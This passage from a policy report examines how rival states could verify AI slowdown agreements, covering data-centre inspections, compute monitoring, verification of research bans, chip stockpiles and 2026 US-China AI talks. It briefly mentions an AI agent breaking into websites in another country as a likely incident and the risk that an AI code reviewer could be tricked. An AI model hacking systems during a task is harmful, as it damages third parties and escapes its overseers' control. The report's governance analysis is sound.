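Another approach is to copy the data entering and leaving a site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device for the link between a data centre and the outside world, though it is only a schematic design so far. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a scheme on MIRI's website, the owner declares what its chips did, and the other side repeats some of the work to check that the results match the recorded traffic. Engineers could add the equipment to existing data centres. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that specialists at a workshop mostly agreed on a first version of this kind, in which neither side has to trust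 the other's chips. The computers that repeat the work would have a restricted outgoing connection to limit what they could leak.

The ratings in the table come from Ansari unless it names someone else.

| Method | How ready is it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting data centres and counting chips | Ready | Takes many inspectors, who cannot watch continuously |
| Timed signals to locate chips | Near-term | Stolen keys |
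| Recognising training from power use and traffic | Ready if owners cooperate, near-term if they cheat | Untested against deliberate evasion |
| Restricting connections between groups of chips | Minor changes needed, according to Scher and Thiergart; speculative if built into chips | Training methods that need little communication |
| Network taps and repeated work | Designs, according to their proponents | Protecting the secrets in the copied traffic |
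| Meters inside chips that count operations | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 more to spread | Physical tampering |

### Are human inspectors enough?

Choussat and Khoja, who work at the Center for AI Safety, think the United States and China could start inspecting each other's AI companies now. Inspectors would work inside the companies, with physical access to the hardware and permission to read staff messages, code and records of chip use, most of which companies already log for their own purposes. Inspectors could find the jobs using the most compute and ask what each was for, or check how long AI agents had worked unsupervised. To look for hidden projects, they would compare chip makers' production and sales records with what each country had declared.

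Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the verification methods they examined needed years of research before they could be used, and Ansari found in 2026 that the methods most needed for treaties were the least mature. The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives a more optimistic assessment. It lists the amount of compute, its location and its division between training and inference as things that people could verify then or in the near future.

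Much of this disagreement is about how much access governments would give foreign inspectors. Most of the unfinished technology is meant to let a state check its rival without learning the rival's secrets, and Scher and Thiergart themselves say that physical inspections can often replace it. A government willing to let foreign officials read its companies' code does not have to wait for the technology.

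Choussat and Khoja are too optimistic in thinking that governments would give up little because staff change jobs and spies steal secrets anyway. A thief gets part of a company's knowledge and may not understand it, while a resident inspector could see nearly all of it, including weaknesses in the company's defences. Choussat and Khoja compare their plan to the inspections between the United States and Russia, but those inspectors counted nuclear warheads and did not get to study the designs. The United States would also reveal more than it learned while its companies were ahead.

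Hidden chips are the other difficulty. Production records would reveal a large shortfall, but Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate suggests that inspectors might start their count with about a million chips missing. That may be tolerable for a slowdown of a year or two that caps training runs near the size of today's largest, because a hidden site would need a long time to exceed the cap. Choussat and Khoja are probably right that inspectors could enforce such a slowdown if both governments let them in. A strict halt lasting decades would need much better ways of finding small sites.

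### How could states verify a ban on research?

In June 2026 Aaron Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft treaty, published *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, which lists 28 methods for checking or supporting research restrictions. The paper considers secret state projects, well-known AI companies and rogue academics as possible violators. Scher sorts the methods into four groups and ranks them within each group by informally weighing their benefits and drawbacks.

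Whistleblowers rank first among the ways to detect secret AI projects. The US securities regulator pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for the informant's family. Intelligence agencies rank second, and would watch for chip rentals, suspicious hiring and revealing messages. Lie detectors and sting operations rank last.

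For monitoring declared companies, Scher's first choice is an AI system that reads a company's code and experiment records. It could report that a program contained a new training algorithm without showing the program to a foreign official. Scher's second choice is resident auditors. An unexplained jump in a model's test scores would be a reason to investigate, but not proof of a violation.

Inspectors would examine the code of large training runs on known chips for unfamiliar methods. A secret team might discover a better algorithm on a few hidden chips, but it would want to use the algorithm on a big cluster, and most big clusters would be under inspection. Software could also search the work of AI models for signs that somebody was using them for forbidden research.

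**Preventing the spread of research tools.** The last group of measures is meant to stop anyone from building or stealing AI models that can do AI research, and to keep existing algorithms and data secure. Scher acknowledges that these measures do more to prevent violations than to detect them.

A state could fairly quickly introduce rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and signed statements from employees, but most checks on the use of chips need further development.

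### Why are small teams so hard to monitor?

Scher cites a study of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had produced about half of them with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. A site with eight chips is less than a thousandth of the size that satellites can reliably find. Scher knows of no method that would locate every such group of chips in the world, and the ideas tested on them are even easier to hide.

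However, a small team is limited by the size of the experiments it can run. Many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, and some of the most important show their full value only in a large training run. Few people have the necessary skills. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the total effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative.

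Automating AI research would remove much of this advantage. If AI models could do the work, a secret project would need chips but hardly any people, so there would be almost nobody to interview or to inform on it. The methods that Scher thinks most likely to expose secret projects would then work much less well. He therefore considers unknown data centres the hardest problem, especially if governments reach an agreement only after AI has become good at research.

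Several other problems remain unsolved. Inspectors would need proof that the AI reviewer had seen all the relevant code and that nobody had tricked it. Improvements in training data are hard to define and detect. Nobody can reliably determine the most a model can do, so an inspector could not certify that an approved model was incapable of research. Scher would like to copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's right to short-notice inspections, but no country has ever used that right. He also warns that governments could use some of these methods for political repression. He reaches no firm view on how well states could verify such a ban.

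### Which rules could rivals agree on?

Rivals are more likely to accept a rule if they can verify it without learning much else about each other.

| Rule | What each side would have to show | What its rival might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Full halt with the chips switched off | Sites, chip counts and electricity use | Where the data centres are and how large |
| Ceiling on training compute | Sites, chip counts and evidence that no large run is under way | Little about methods, if restricted connections are enough |
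| Waiting period for new models | Training dates and records of internal use | Unreleased models and how the company does research |
| Allocation rule | The purpose of every large job | Research plans and perhaps customers' data |
| Method mandate | Training code, test results and safety evidence | Training methods and weaknesses in the models |
| Research restriction | Code, experiment records and access to researchers | Nearly everything the company knows |

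A waiting period is one of the easiest rules for a government to enforce on its own companies, but checking that a rival country is following one requires some of the deepest access. A ceiling on training compute looks more promising because it is milder than a halt, lets companies keep serving customers, and leaves mostly physical evidence of compliance. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* casts doubt on rules of this kind, arguing that totals such as training compute reveal too little to rule out covert development. Inspectors might still have to examine samples of individual computing jobs.

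Military data centres complicate even the simplest rule. If the agreement exempted them, a government could move forbidden work there. If it covered them, each side would have to let its main rival into sites it normally keeps secret.

Countries could avoid some of these difficulties in two ways. The first is to make all AI research public. *AI 2040*, AI Futures Project's plan for an international agreement, recommends this so that inspectors have fewer secrets to protect, though the country in the lead would lose the most. The second is to have no inspections. Each country could regulate its own companies, judge the other's progress from released models and intelligence reports, and adjust its rules accordingly. AI Futures Project suggests something similar for its proposed limit on risk. The United States would relax the limit if China accelerated, and respond in kind if China adopted comparable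 rules. Such an arrangement would be easy to start and would reveal almost none of either side's secrets, but either side could cheat for months before the other noticed.

### What if an agreement collapses?

During an agreement, companies might keep buying chips that they aren't allowed to use to improve their models. The AI Futures Project compares this unused capacity to dry tinder because it could fuel very rapid progress once the agreement ended.

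Suppose a company starts with 100,000 chips and doubles the number every year, and an agreement lets it use 5% of them for capability research. After three years it has 800,000 chips and uses 40,000 for that research. If the agreement then collapsed and the company put half its chips on capability research, the number would rise tenfold, to 400,000, in days. The company might also have stored training data and a list of promising experiments. Safety researchers would have had three extra years, but they might then face several years of postponed progress within a few months.

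The danger also makes the agreement more likely to collapse. The country with more chips would gain most from a sudden race, so the other might leave early if it expected the agreement to fail. *AI 2040* therefore includes a scheme that AI Futures Project calls mutually assured compute destruction, under which neither side could expect to break the agreement and keep its stockpile of chips. The scheme might deter a government from leaving, but a false alarm could be extremely expensive.

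A simpler precaution is to limit the stockpile of chips, but only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include caps on chip production. Governments could also let models improve a little each year during the slowdown, which would leave less postponed progress to release at once. Lifting the restrictions in stages would help too, but only if the agreement ended as planned.

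### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

Neither the United States nor China has adopted the kind of slowdown that Amodei and the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" had in mind. At a meeting with President Xi in Washington in September 2026, President Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

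The summit did produce an agreement to talk. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts. China's has the same two elements but calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Each side describes the purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits, and neither description mentions slowing development. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's Foreign Ministry said that it respected the American wording and that countries should exchange views and seek consensus as the technology develops.

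On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology. He planned to advance the dialogue when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week. But as of 17 November, officials had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

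Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to require their leading companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to share with each other. The United States has no such national reporting requirement. A likely example of an incident to share is an AI agent that breaks into websites in the other country.

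A channel for reporting accidents falls far short of placing inspectors in data centres. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the results of the September summit might already be close to the limit of what US-China relations allow. He said China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He still thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks. According to The Straits Times, Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
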